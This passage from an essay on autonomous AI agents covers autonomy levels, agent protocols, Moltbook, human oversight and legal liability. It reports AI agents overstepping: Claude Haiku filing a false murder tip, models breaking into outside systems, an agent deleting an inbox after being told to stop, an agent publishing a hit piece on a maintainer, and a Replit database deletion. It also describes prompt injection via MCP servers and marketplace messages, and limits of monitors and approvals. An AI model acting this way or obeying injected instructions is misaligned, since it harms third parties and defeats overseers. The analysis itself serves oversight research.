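A high bot share is therefore almost no evidence that machines are creating services, because a scraper can request the same price every minute without creating anything, while an agent that creates a service may add very little traffic. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write its newsletter, Prebid Brief. By comparison, Cloudflare handles over 81 million requests a second (Belson, 2025, *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*).

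Money would be a better measure than requests, but the estimates are rough. Osmonbekov reports that the research firm PitchBook estimates agents do about 1% of the $20 trillion of work people could plausibly give them, or $200 billion. The startup Forsy puts the value agents produce at $36 billion a year. Neither figure separates work a person requested from work an agent identified on its own.

### What agents may do without asking

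The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), from a team led by the University of Cambridge, documents 30 widely used agents. It rates their autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Browser agents, which operate websites for a user, rate L4 or L5, leaving the user little chance to intervene during a task. Companies' own agents rate L1 or L2 while staff design them and L3 to L5 once in use.

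These ratings measure autonomy, not proactivity. A browser agent operating at L5 can book an entire holiday after its user has chosen the destination, dates and budget.

Outsiders can learn much less about how safe these agents are. Only four of the 30 have their own published formal safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The Index relies heavily on what developers disclose. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% had responded by publication.

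Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that most stretches of work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted under a minute, but the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, but they were still supervising work they had asked for.

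### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, gives its owners more freedom than most commercial products. It grew out of the assistant that surprised Peter Steinberger by transcribing a voice message. People usually run it on their own computers, and it relies on larger models such as Claude or DeepSeek for reasoning, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb*. A timer called a heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals to check a list of standing tasks. This lets it act without a new prompt, though the owner controls the list and the timer.

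Some owners have used this freedom badly. HUMAN Security found OpenClaw agents faking visits from social media and searching websites for hidden directories.

In January 2026, thousands of these agents began to meet on Moltbook, a discussion forum similar to Reddit but meant only for agents. Owners sent their agents the site's instructions for registering and returning every few hours. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents. The agents wrote about memory and identity, complained about "my human", and appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism. To many people, they seemed to have begun forming a society by themselves.

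The site had far more accounts than participants. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who accessed the site's database, found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site also had little or no way to check whether an agent was running an account, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone can't show how much of the activity people had prompted.

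*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to test whether agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that wakes each agent, produces posts at regular intervals, but repeated prompting by a person makes the intervals irregular. By this test, about 15% of the agents with enough posts to judge were clearly autonomous, and about 55% showed signs of human influence. None of the six viral episodes the study traced started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments.

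The test can err in both directions. A slow computer could make an independent agent's posts irregular, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may be following its owner's instruction to preach. Regular posting shows that nobody prompted a particular post, but not that the agent chose the subject.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that the agents hardly adapted to those they talked to, and that none kept its influence for long. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, describes shallow conversations, few mutual exchanges and many near-identical posts. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

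A group of agents trying to meet a need would have to do better than this, because one agent's observation is useful only if another agent uses it. But Moltbook was built for conversation, so it was not a fair test of whether agents can work together.

### How agents find and use services

To use another company's service, an agent has to know what the service does and how to request it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for this. A company runs a program, called a server, that lists the company's tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The agent reads the list, picks a tool, sends the inputs and receives a result.

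A tool takes fixed inputs, but working with another agent may take a conversation. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets an agent publish a "card" that lists its skills and address. The woman with the flickering light could have her agent use A2A to contact an electrical firm's agent and request a visit. The firm's agent would open a task and mark it as waiting for information while it asked which fuse had blown. It would mark the task as complete after making the booking.

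Shopping needs further rules, because a purchase involves a price, an address and a payment. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025. Suppose a left-handed man asks his agent for a tin opener costing no more than $20 with delivery. The purchase might go as follows:

1. The agent searches a shop's catalogue, perhaps through an MCP tool, and finds a left-handed tin opener for $14.
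2. It sends the shop the product number and the man's address. The shop opens a checkout and offers delivery for $4, or for $9 by the next day.
3. The agent chooses the cheaper delivery, and the shop confirms a total of $18.
4. The man reviews the order and approves it. His payment provider issues a token, a temporary code that only this shop can use, for no more than $18.
5. The agent passes the token to the shop, which charges it and returns an order number.

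The shop never sees the man's card number and is still responsible for delivery and returns. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also covers purchases when the user is away. The user signs a statement in advance, such as one allowing the agent to buy the tin opener if the price falls below $12, and the agent shows it to the seller as proof that it is authorized. For small payments between programs, x402 can replace the checkout.

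Connecting agents to strangers' services also exposes them to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* reports a warning from Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, that a malicious MCP server can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the text it returns. A product description might include an instruction to order ten more. The token's $18 limit would block the extra payment, but nothing in the checkout would stop the agent from following a seller's instruction to choose a worse tin opener.

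All these protocols begin with a service that somebody already offers. If no shop stocks a left-handed tin opener, the search returns nothing and the exchange ends. Ten thousand failed searches would be good evidence of a need, but the protocols have no step that collects them or passes them to an agent that could have the product made.

### Could a network find needs that no agent looks for?

People who hope that a crowd of agents will do more than its members could alone often appeal to *emergence*, the appearance of a pattern in the whole that no participant designed. For example, when one driver on a busy motorway brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a traffic jam forms and moves slowly backwards, although every driver is trying to go forwards.

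By this definition, Moltbook showed emergence. An average of 2.91 steps connected one agent to another through their interactions, and no agent had planned that. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* points out that many kinds of networks develop such patterns, so the patterns don't require intelligence or a shared purpose. The price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena were not emergent, because particular agents proposed them. The division of labour in Gas Town, a system in which dozens of coding agents monitor one another's work, isn't emergent either, because the programmer Steve Yegge designed the agents' roles.

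Emergence isn't necessarily useful, either. Traffic jams, for example, are emergent. For a group of agents to meet a need this way, their separate actions would have to produce a service that leaves someone better off and that no person or agent planned.

Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* contains the most detailed proposal for a network that would coordinate needs and services. It builds on AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of an *offer network*, in which software matches what people offer with what others need, without using money. A public database would hold offers, demands, and rules of the form "if *a* is available, someone can produce *b*". Each demand would have a strength that represents its importance.

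The software could work backwards through the rules from a demand to an existing offer, as the planner did when it booked an electrician, or forwards from an offer to something somebody wants. If it found no complete chain, it would work out the smallest steps needed to fill the gap. It would strengthen rules that work and try new combinations of them, so it could in principle arrive at a service nobody had thought of.

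Longer chains of exchange give each person more possible trades. Suppose 1,000 people each offer one of 100 kinds of service and want one, both chosen at random. A given person can expect to find only 0.1 partners for a direct swap (1,000 / 100²). With three people, where each helps the next and the last helps the first, the expected number of possible exchanges is about 1 (1,000² / 100³). With four it is about 10. Software can search for these loops far faster than people. But if each person has a 10% chance of dropping out, a loop of four stays intact only about 66% of the time.

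Heylighen's approach has one clear advantage over a market. People could ask for things that nobody can buy, such as friendship or clean air, and someone who can't afford an electrician could still register a strong demand for one.

It is difficult to decide how strong a demand is. A person who pays $200 for a repair gives up something else, but anyone can call a demand urgent without giving anything up, so everyone has a reason to do it. Heylighen wants the network to find trade-offs or solutions that suit both sides when desires conflict, but it would need honest information to do so. It would also depend on people to enter their demands, and they may misjudge what they need. If a woman with faulty wiring asked for a light bulb, the network would find her one and leave the wiring unrepaired.

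He expects such a system to solve poverty, inequality and economic booms and busts, and calls the future it would bring "utopian but realizable". These claims are about an entire economy that doesn't exist, while experiments with agents have tested the much smaller claim that software can match buyers with sellers well.

### Agent markets in practice

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built and tested with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, which traded restaurant meals and home repairs. Each customer agent received a written request, such as one for particular dishes and outdoor seating. It then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their proposals and paid. The researchers measured success as the total value of the purchases to the customers minus the prices.

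The leading models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them a few suitable businesses, but they did worse with more choice. GPT-5's score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 when the number of results rose from three to 100, because agents contacted only a few of the businesses and often settled for an acceptable one. Agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering something better. Some weaker models sent all their payments to dishonest businesses that hid instructions in their messages.

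If this bias persists, a market of agents will reward sellers for speed, even though no buyer wants that. A new service that suits customers better could fail because its agent took a few seconds longer to answer. However, the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

In an experiment called *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents representing them then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, an average of about $22, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards.

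Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but honoured the deals from only one run. In some of the others, it gave certain employees a weaker model. They got worse deals than those with the stronger model but did not seem to notice. People's instructions on how to negotiate made little difference to prices or the chance of a sale.

Project Deal shows that agents can complete small trades that people are willing to honour. The participants, though, were colleagues at an AI company and had little reason to cheat one another. They had also told Claude what they had and what they wanted. The agents matched these well, which is the first thing an offer network would do. No agent reported that several employees lacked the same thing and arranged for someone to make it.

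No documented group of agents has yet found a human need and met it without a person setting the task. Researchers wrote the requests in Microsoft's market, and employees supplied them in Anthropic's. The thousand agents that built an operating system with Fable 5.2 were working on an engineer's idea. The nearest case may be the rule Steve-001 added for settling disputes between its agents. No person had pointed out the problem it fixed, but that problem belonged to the agents and was not a human need.

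Convincing evidence might be a case where personal agents with different owners notice that their users keep getting stuck on the same tax form and share a summary of the problem. Another agent then builds a guide, and people who use it finish the form sooner. The logs would have to show that nobody had told any of the agents to look for trouble with tax forms or to build something if they found it.

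## Human oversight of services nobody requested

*Oversight* is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The person who requests work usually checks it. Suppose agents notice that thousands of people are stuck on the same tax form and publish a guide to it. If the guide is wrong about a single box, everyone who follows it will file an incorrect return. Nobody requested the guide, so someone else has to check it and decide what to check it against.

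### Four powers

An overseer could approve the guide before it goes online, watch how people use it, stop it by taking it down, or undo its effects by getting the wrong returns corrected. An overseer may have one of these powers without the others. Taking the guide down doesn't correct returns that people have already filed, and an operator may have a complete log of an agent's actions but no way to interrupt them.

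Human approval is useful only if it comes before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks about an irreversible action it has already taken, people are notified of the action but have no control over it.

An agent may keep acting after a person tells it to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only text, which a model can fail to follow. A limit in the harness is stronger because the harness can block a deletion whatever the model writes.

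Undoing what a service has done is often the hardest part of oversight. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo an email that people have already read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, may be impossible after irreversible actions.

The user of a personal assistant can hold all four powers and has a strong reason to use them. The operator of a public service such as the tax guide may be able to approve, watch and stop it, but its readers can only stop using it, perhaps after they have already filed their taxes.

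### Levels of autonomy

The *2025 AI Agent Index* takes its L1 to L5 scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
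| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and approves consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

(Here "operator" means a user who directs the work, not the person or company behind the agent.)

Feng and colleagues imagine someone asking an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L2 the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At L4 the agent chooses the format of the report and asks only for confirmation. At L5 it delivers the report without asking. The model and its tools are the same at every level, so developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and making it more capable does not automatically make it more autonomous.

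At L5, the user can still watch and stop the agent but can no longer approve anything. The scale doesn't cover whether the agent's actions can be undone, which depends more on what those actions were than on the user's role.

The levels by themselves are also a poor measure of danger. An agent that can only use a calculator could run unwatched without harming anyone. And if an L4 agent needs just one easy approval before it starts earning money, Feng and colleagues consider it about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

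*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. An agent permitted to handle purchases might be limited to proposing them, or might need a person's approval before making them. At the highest level, an agent can also delegate limited authority to other agents.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request. This works for a requested report on the economy, but the scale leaves out the people who read an unrequested tax guide, even though its mistakes would affect them.

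### The mandate argument

The main difficulty in overseeing an agent that finds its own work can be put as an argument:

1. To oversee an agent, a person compares its conduct with an instruction.
2. An agent that chooses its own tasks has no instruction for each task, only a mandate.
3. A mandate doesn't settle which tasks are worth doing or what would count as doing them well.
4. Therefore, the overseer has no clear standard for judging the agent.

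The nonprofit Sage gave a group of agents in AI Village, its public experiment, the goal "Do random acts of kindness!" AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that at Christmas 2025 the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to developers and educators. Two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. A third, Rob Pike, replied with an obscenity, according to Gizmodo.

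An overseer who compared the emails with the goal might have approved them, since thanking people is normally kind. But the recipients, who hadn't agreed to take part, objected. The agents then wrote guidance on consent and built a prototype of a platform that people could choose to join.

The first premise is too strong, because an overseer can always judge an agent by the law and ordinary decency as well as by its instructions. Nobody needs to read an agent's instructions to know that it shouldn't invent evidence about a murder. The law and decency rule out many bad actions, but they don't show whether a harmless service is worth building.

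The second premise is true, but a mandate can contain much more than Luna's one directive to make a profit. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a mandate as a record of what a person has authorised and can revoke, including the goal, scope, duration, acceptable risk and constraints. An overseer could check an agent's conduct against each of these terms.

The third premise also applies to ordinary requests, though less strongly. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the idea to instructions for AI. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract is not feasible for AI systems because nobody can list every possible outcome in advance.

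Agents do overstep specific requests. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions short and had a language model continue each one in the user's place. They tested three coding agents in three scenarios, for a total of 900 runs. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, so an agent that changed the program went beyond the request. In another, the agent had to edit a locked file.

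Lim and Neo found overstepping in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the agent and the scenario. Most of it was minor, with average scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. When a written rule explicitly forbade overriding the file's protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 did not. Having a clear rule also made Kimi K3's fault easy to identify.

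The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a mandate gives the overseer an incomplete standard. Most importantly, the mandate doesn't establish whether anyone needs the service, and the overseer may not be able to find this out from the agent's own records.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a monitor that reads only an agent's records can't always tell whether the agent kept to its goal. If two runs leave identical records but the agent kept to its goal in only one, the monitor must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. For example, an agent might run a reminder service with 400 subscribers at $5 a month. Its accounts could look the same whether the subscribers value the reminders or have forgotten that they are paying, so somebody has to ask them.

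### Giving the overseer a standard

A budget is the simplest remedy, but it limits the operator's losses better than it limits harm to others. Hundreds of thank-you emails cost almost nothing to send, so no sensible budget would have prevented them.

A harness can enforce a list of permitted actions. But agents can respect every permission and still exceed the task, according to software practitioners cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). If a user refuses permission, agents normally look for another way to finish the work. That helps if the user objected to the method, but not if they objected to the aim.

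A strict list also makes it hard for an agent to create a service that nobody foresaw. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that agents work freely within an approved mandate and refer any commitment beyond it to their user. An agent could then draft a tax guide by itself but would have to ask its user before promising readers that the guide was correct.

In a *reversible trial*, the agent might offer the guide to 50 volunteers, and an accountant could check their returns before filing. This provides evidence from outside the agent's records while mistakes can still be corrected. But small trials can miss rare problems. If the guide misleads one reader in 50 on average, there is about a 36% chance that it will mislead none of the volunteers (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Among 10,000 readers, it would produce about 200 wrong returns.

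*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility to decide when people must step in, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. A record of reliability is most informative about similar work, so an agent that has written ten good tax guides hasn't shown that it can give medical advice.

The best remedy is probably for a person to review the proposed need before the agent builds anything. The agent would describe who has the problem, what evidence it has of the problem besides its own sales, what it wants to build, who else the service would affect, and what result should lead to shutting the service down. Once a person approves the proposal, it becomes a specific instruction that the overseer can compare the agent's conduct with.

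There is some evidence that people take proposals more seriously than individual actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a plan also gives users more to disagree with as a matter of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in plans.

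If a person must approve a service before it goes ahead, the machine can still find the need and propose the service, but it no longer takes the third step, deciding to act, by itself. An operator who wants a machine to do all five steps therefore has to give up this check.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints people have set. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

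The definition matters because the top level of their scale covers any model that creates and runs new code. Ordinary coding agents do that, and so does Poppins whenever it builds someone a diagram tool. Banning all of these would be drastic, but the narrower definition, which refers to constraints, covers far fewer systems and makes the position more plausible.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the premise that people face more risk as they hand over more control. They examined 14 values, including privacy, security and truthfulness, using research, product marketing and news reports. They found that an agent's errors can compound over several steps, and that individually safe steps can be harmful in combination. They also found that autonomy could either help or harm some values, such as efficiency and equity. Their work is a structured argument about what could go wrong and does not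 measure how often it does. The premise holds only if everything else stays the same, because risk depends on what an agent can reach as well as how closely people supervise it, as the calculator example shows.

The next premise is that an agent writing its own code can exceed the limits its developers set. A common safeguard is to run the code in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and connections a program can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84%. But people sometimes configure a sandbox incorrectly, and then it doesn't protect them.

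Mitchell and colleagues also hold that human control prevents disasters. They cite a 1980 case in which American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example is strong, but someone approving an agent's fortieth command of the afternoon doesn't have the independent information those people had, or as good a reason to check.

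#### How well do approvals work?

Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would refuse a dangerous one, using 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

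Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than programmers with their own projects. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

Yan's results reflect better on human judgment. She had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on automated review, and others set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

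The standing rules worked worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. People asked to decide on each action did at least as well as the automated review, perhaps because 18 requests were too few to tire them.

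Li and colleagues offer a way to decide how often to check. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability pᴸ. To keep this at or above a target τ, the checks can be at most

L = ln τ / ln p

steps apart, rounded down. If p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, a check is due every 13 steps. With a target of 0.9, it is due every two steps. An agent also needs a check before any irreversible action, whatever the formula gives.

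The result depends heavily on how many mistakes the checks catch. With 100 steps and a check every 13, Li and colleagues calculate at most a 3.8% chance that any check leaves a mistake uncorrected, assuming that checks catch 99% of mistakes. If checks caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the same formula would give about 99%. Reviewing a finished stage of work is different from approving a command, so this last figure is only an illustration. But scheduling more checks achieves little if people don't pay attention to them.

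#### Is full autonomy worth having?

The last premise is that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Mitchell and colleagues report the opposing view that powerful autonomous systems could correct for human irrationality and help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that even very capable systems should remain under some human control.

A more practical objection is that oversight takes up the time people hope to save by using an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that this burden can undermine the main reason for having one. Anthropic reports that business customers using the automated check submit about 25% more code changes, although those customers may already have been more productive. Feng and colleagues add that people can make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow.

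These are good objections to approving every step, which Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for. Anthropic's automated check follows limits that people wrote, returns to manual approval when the agent keeps running into them, and lets the user switch it off, so the system is still semi-autonomous. None of the objections justifies building an agent that nobody can refuse or stop, and the strongest evidence against constant approval also supports better automatic limits.

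### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

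Nobody had told Claude to contact the police. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to an Anthropic passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. This is the weakness of listing forbidden actions, since a list of permitted actions would have excluded the form unless someone had thought to include it.

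In other cases, a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and models accessed public data that normally costs money. Haiku was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Anthropic called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, since there was no restriction to work around.

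Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. But Anthropic didn't find the submission until 28 September, 72 days later, and took another nine days to notify the police, who hadn't known that a machine had sent the tip. They called the delay "unacceptable".

### Finding mistakes in the logs

Anthropic had a record of the false tip all along, but nobody found that record for 72 days, so it did not help anyone stop the mistake. The company could later use the record to establish what Claude had written, when, and under what instructions.

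Anthropic had already been similarly slow to discover more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July.

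Oversight is difficult partly because there are so many records to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one a minute would take about 4,000 years of full-time work. Software can search them much faster, but a monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would still produce about 48,000 false alarms for people to examine.

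Services that involve several agents are even harder to oversee. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), there is no validated method for judging whether oversight keeps pace with risk when agents delegate work to one another.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. After discovering the unintended actions it disclosed in October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This works for tests, but a service that deals with the public has to stay connected.

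Outsiders can help too. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the break-ins, initially for eight weeks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House now requires AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. This gives people a chance to undo the harm, but only after somebody has detected it.

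### Harms outside company tests

Agents have also gone beyond their tasks in ordinary use. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person who understands any new code. The agent then published an angry attack on him, as Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) recounts. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. The agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware, but some people who had read the attack may not have seen the apology.

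Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation, at a time when nobody was supposed to change the code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request for approval did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

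These cases show that the harms are real but not how common they are, because people rarely report the days when an agent behaves well. Most of the cases also began with a task somebody set. Few agents choose their own services, so there is much less evidence about them.

### Identifiers, logs and spending limits

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to make agents easier to oversee. An *agent identifier* is a label that shows people and programs that they are dealing with an agent, and it can also show who is responsible for that agent. If the false tip had carried one, the Philadelphia police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning.

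The AI agent that attacked Shambaugh stayed active afterward while nobody claimed it, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The title of a later post by Shambaugh, listed on Longterm Wiki, indicates that the agent's operator eventually came forward. Until then, outsiders had no one to ask to stop the agent and couldn't tell whether a person had ordered the attack.

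Cloudflare's bot verification, a limited form of identification already in wide use, shows a website which company runs a program, but not who started an agent or what they authorized it to do. Publishing every operator's name would expose private individuals, so a better system might work like car number plates, which only the authorities can trace.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An independent body would test the agent before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. An agent that builds its own tools might therefore need a new certificate very often.

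An *activity log* records what an agent did and, ideally, what it was responding to. AI Village publishes its agents' actions for anyone to replay. Willison, who had no connection with the project, used this record to work out how the agents came to email Pike. Few operators publish such a record, and a shop or medical service would have to remove its customers' details before doing so.

A log is more useful if it also records why the agent believed it had permission. Tang and colleagues keep permissions in a separate ledger, which changes only when the user gives verified consent, alters the scope or withdraws permission. An overseer could then tell an agent that ignored a limit from one whose user had removed it.

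Spending limits have the best record in real use. Each business in *Make Me a Million-Bench* could spend only the money in its account, and payment tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol cap the amount of a single purchase.

A limit on payments may not limit long-term commitments, such as the three-year electricity contract that Mona signed for its café. If such a contract cost $300 a month, a monthly limit of $500 would allow it, even though the total would be $10,800. A better limit would count the full amount on the day the agent commits to it.

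## Who is responsible for what such a machine does

Suppose an operator gives an agent $1,000 and tells it to earn money by offering useful services online. The agent reads health forums and finds that many people don't know which of their medicines they can safely take together. It builds a website that checks for conflicts and sells subscriptions at $5 a month. One customer takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and wants to add a painkiller containing ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. The website doesn't recognise the painkiller's brand name and reports no conflict. Two weeks later the customer is in hospital with internal bleeding, and the treatment costs $60,000.

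Nobody ordered the medicine checker, and the operator has never heard of it. The man could try to recover his costs from the operator, the developer of the language model, the maker of the harness, the company that hosts the website, or the agent itself.

### The operator

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the *principal*, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, excludes computer programs from this definition and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the checker is the operator's tool, even if the operator knew little or nothing about it.

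Agency law can still guide courts on contracts. A principal must honour a deal if the agent had actual authority to make it, or if the principal's conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent did (*apparent authority*). *Agentic AI Part II*, from the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, applies both ideas to consumers' AI agents. Whether a consumer is bound will probably depend on what they delegated, how they set the agent up, and what confirmations it required. By the same reasoning, the medicine checker's operator would probably have to honour a $5 subscription, though perhaps not a deal as strange as Claudius's onion contract.

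When an employee injures someone at work, the employer must pay, but only if the employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule, known as *respondeat superior*, is hard to extend to software, which has no legal duties to break. The Institute would rather give AI agents duties of their own than have courts pretend that a person did what the software did.

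If courts extended the rule, a broad mandate would make it harder for the operator to avoid liability. Employers can usually avoid liability when an employee was pursuing his own business. An agent told to buy candles would be acting far outside its job if it set up a medicine checker instead, but an agent told to earn money from useful services would be doing what the operator wanted.

The man's simplest claim is that the operator was negligent. He would have to show that the operator owed him a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. The operator could reply that nobody can take care over a product they have never seen, but giving the agent so much freedom may itself have been careless.

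American courts sometimes assess care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P · L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the operator $200 to have the harness block medical services, and that without the block there is a 1% chance of an injury like this one. The expected loss is 0.01 × $60,000 = $600, so the operator should have paid for the block. To see this, the operator only needs to know that an agent free to sell anything might sell something dangerous.

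It is likely to become easier to prove that an injury was foreseeable. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) argues that the more often AI agents commit break-ins, the harder it is for a company to call the next one unforeseeable. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) also disputes the common assumption that AI is too unpredictable for the ordinary rules on causation.

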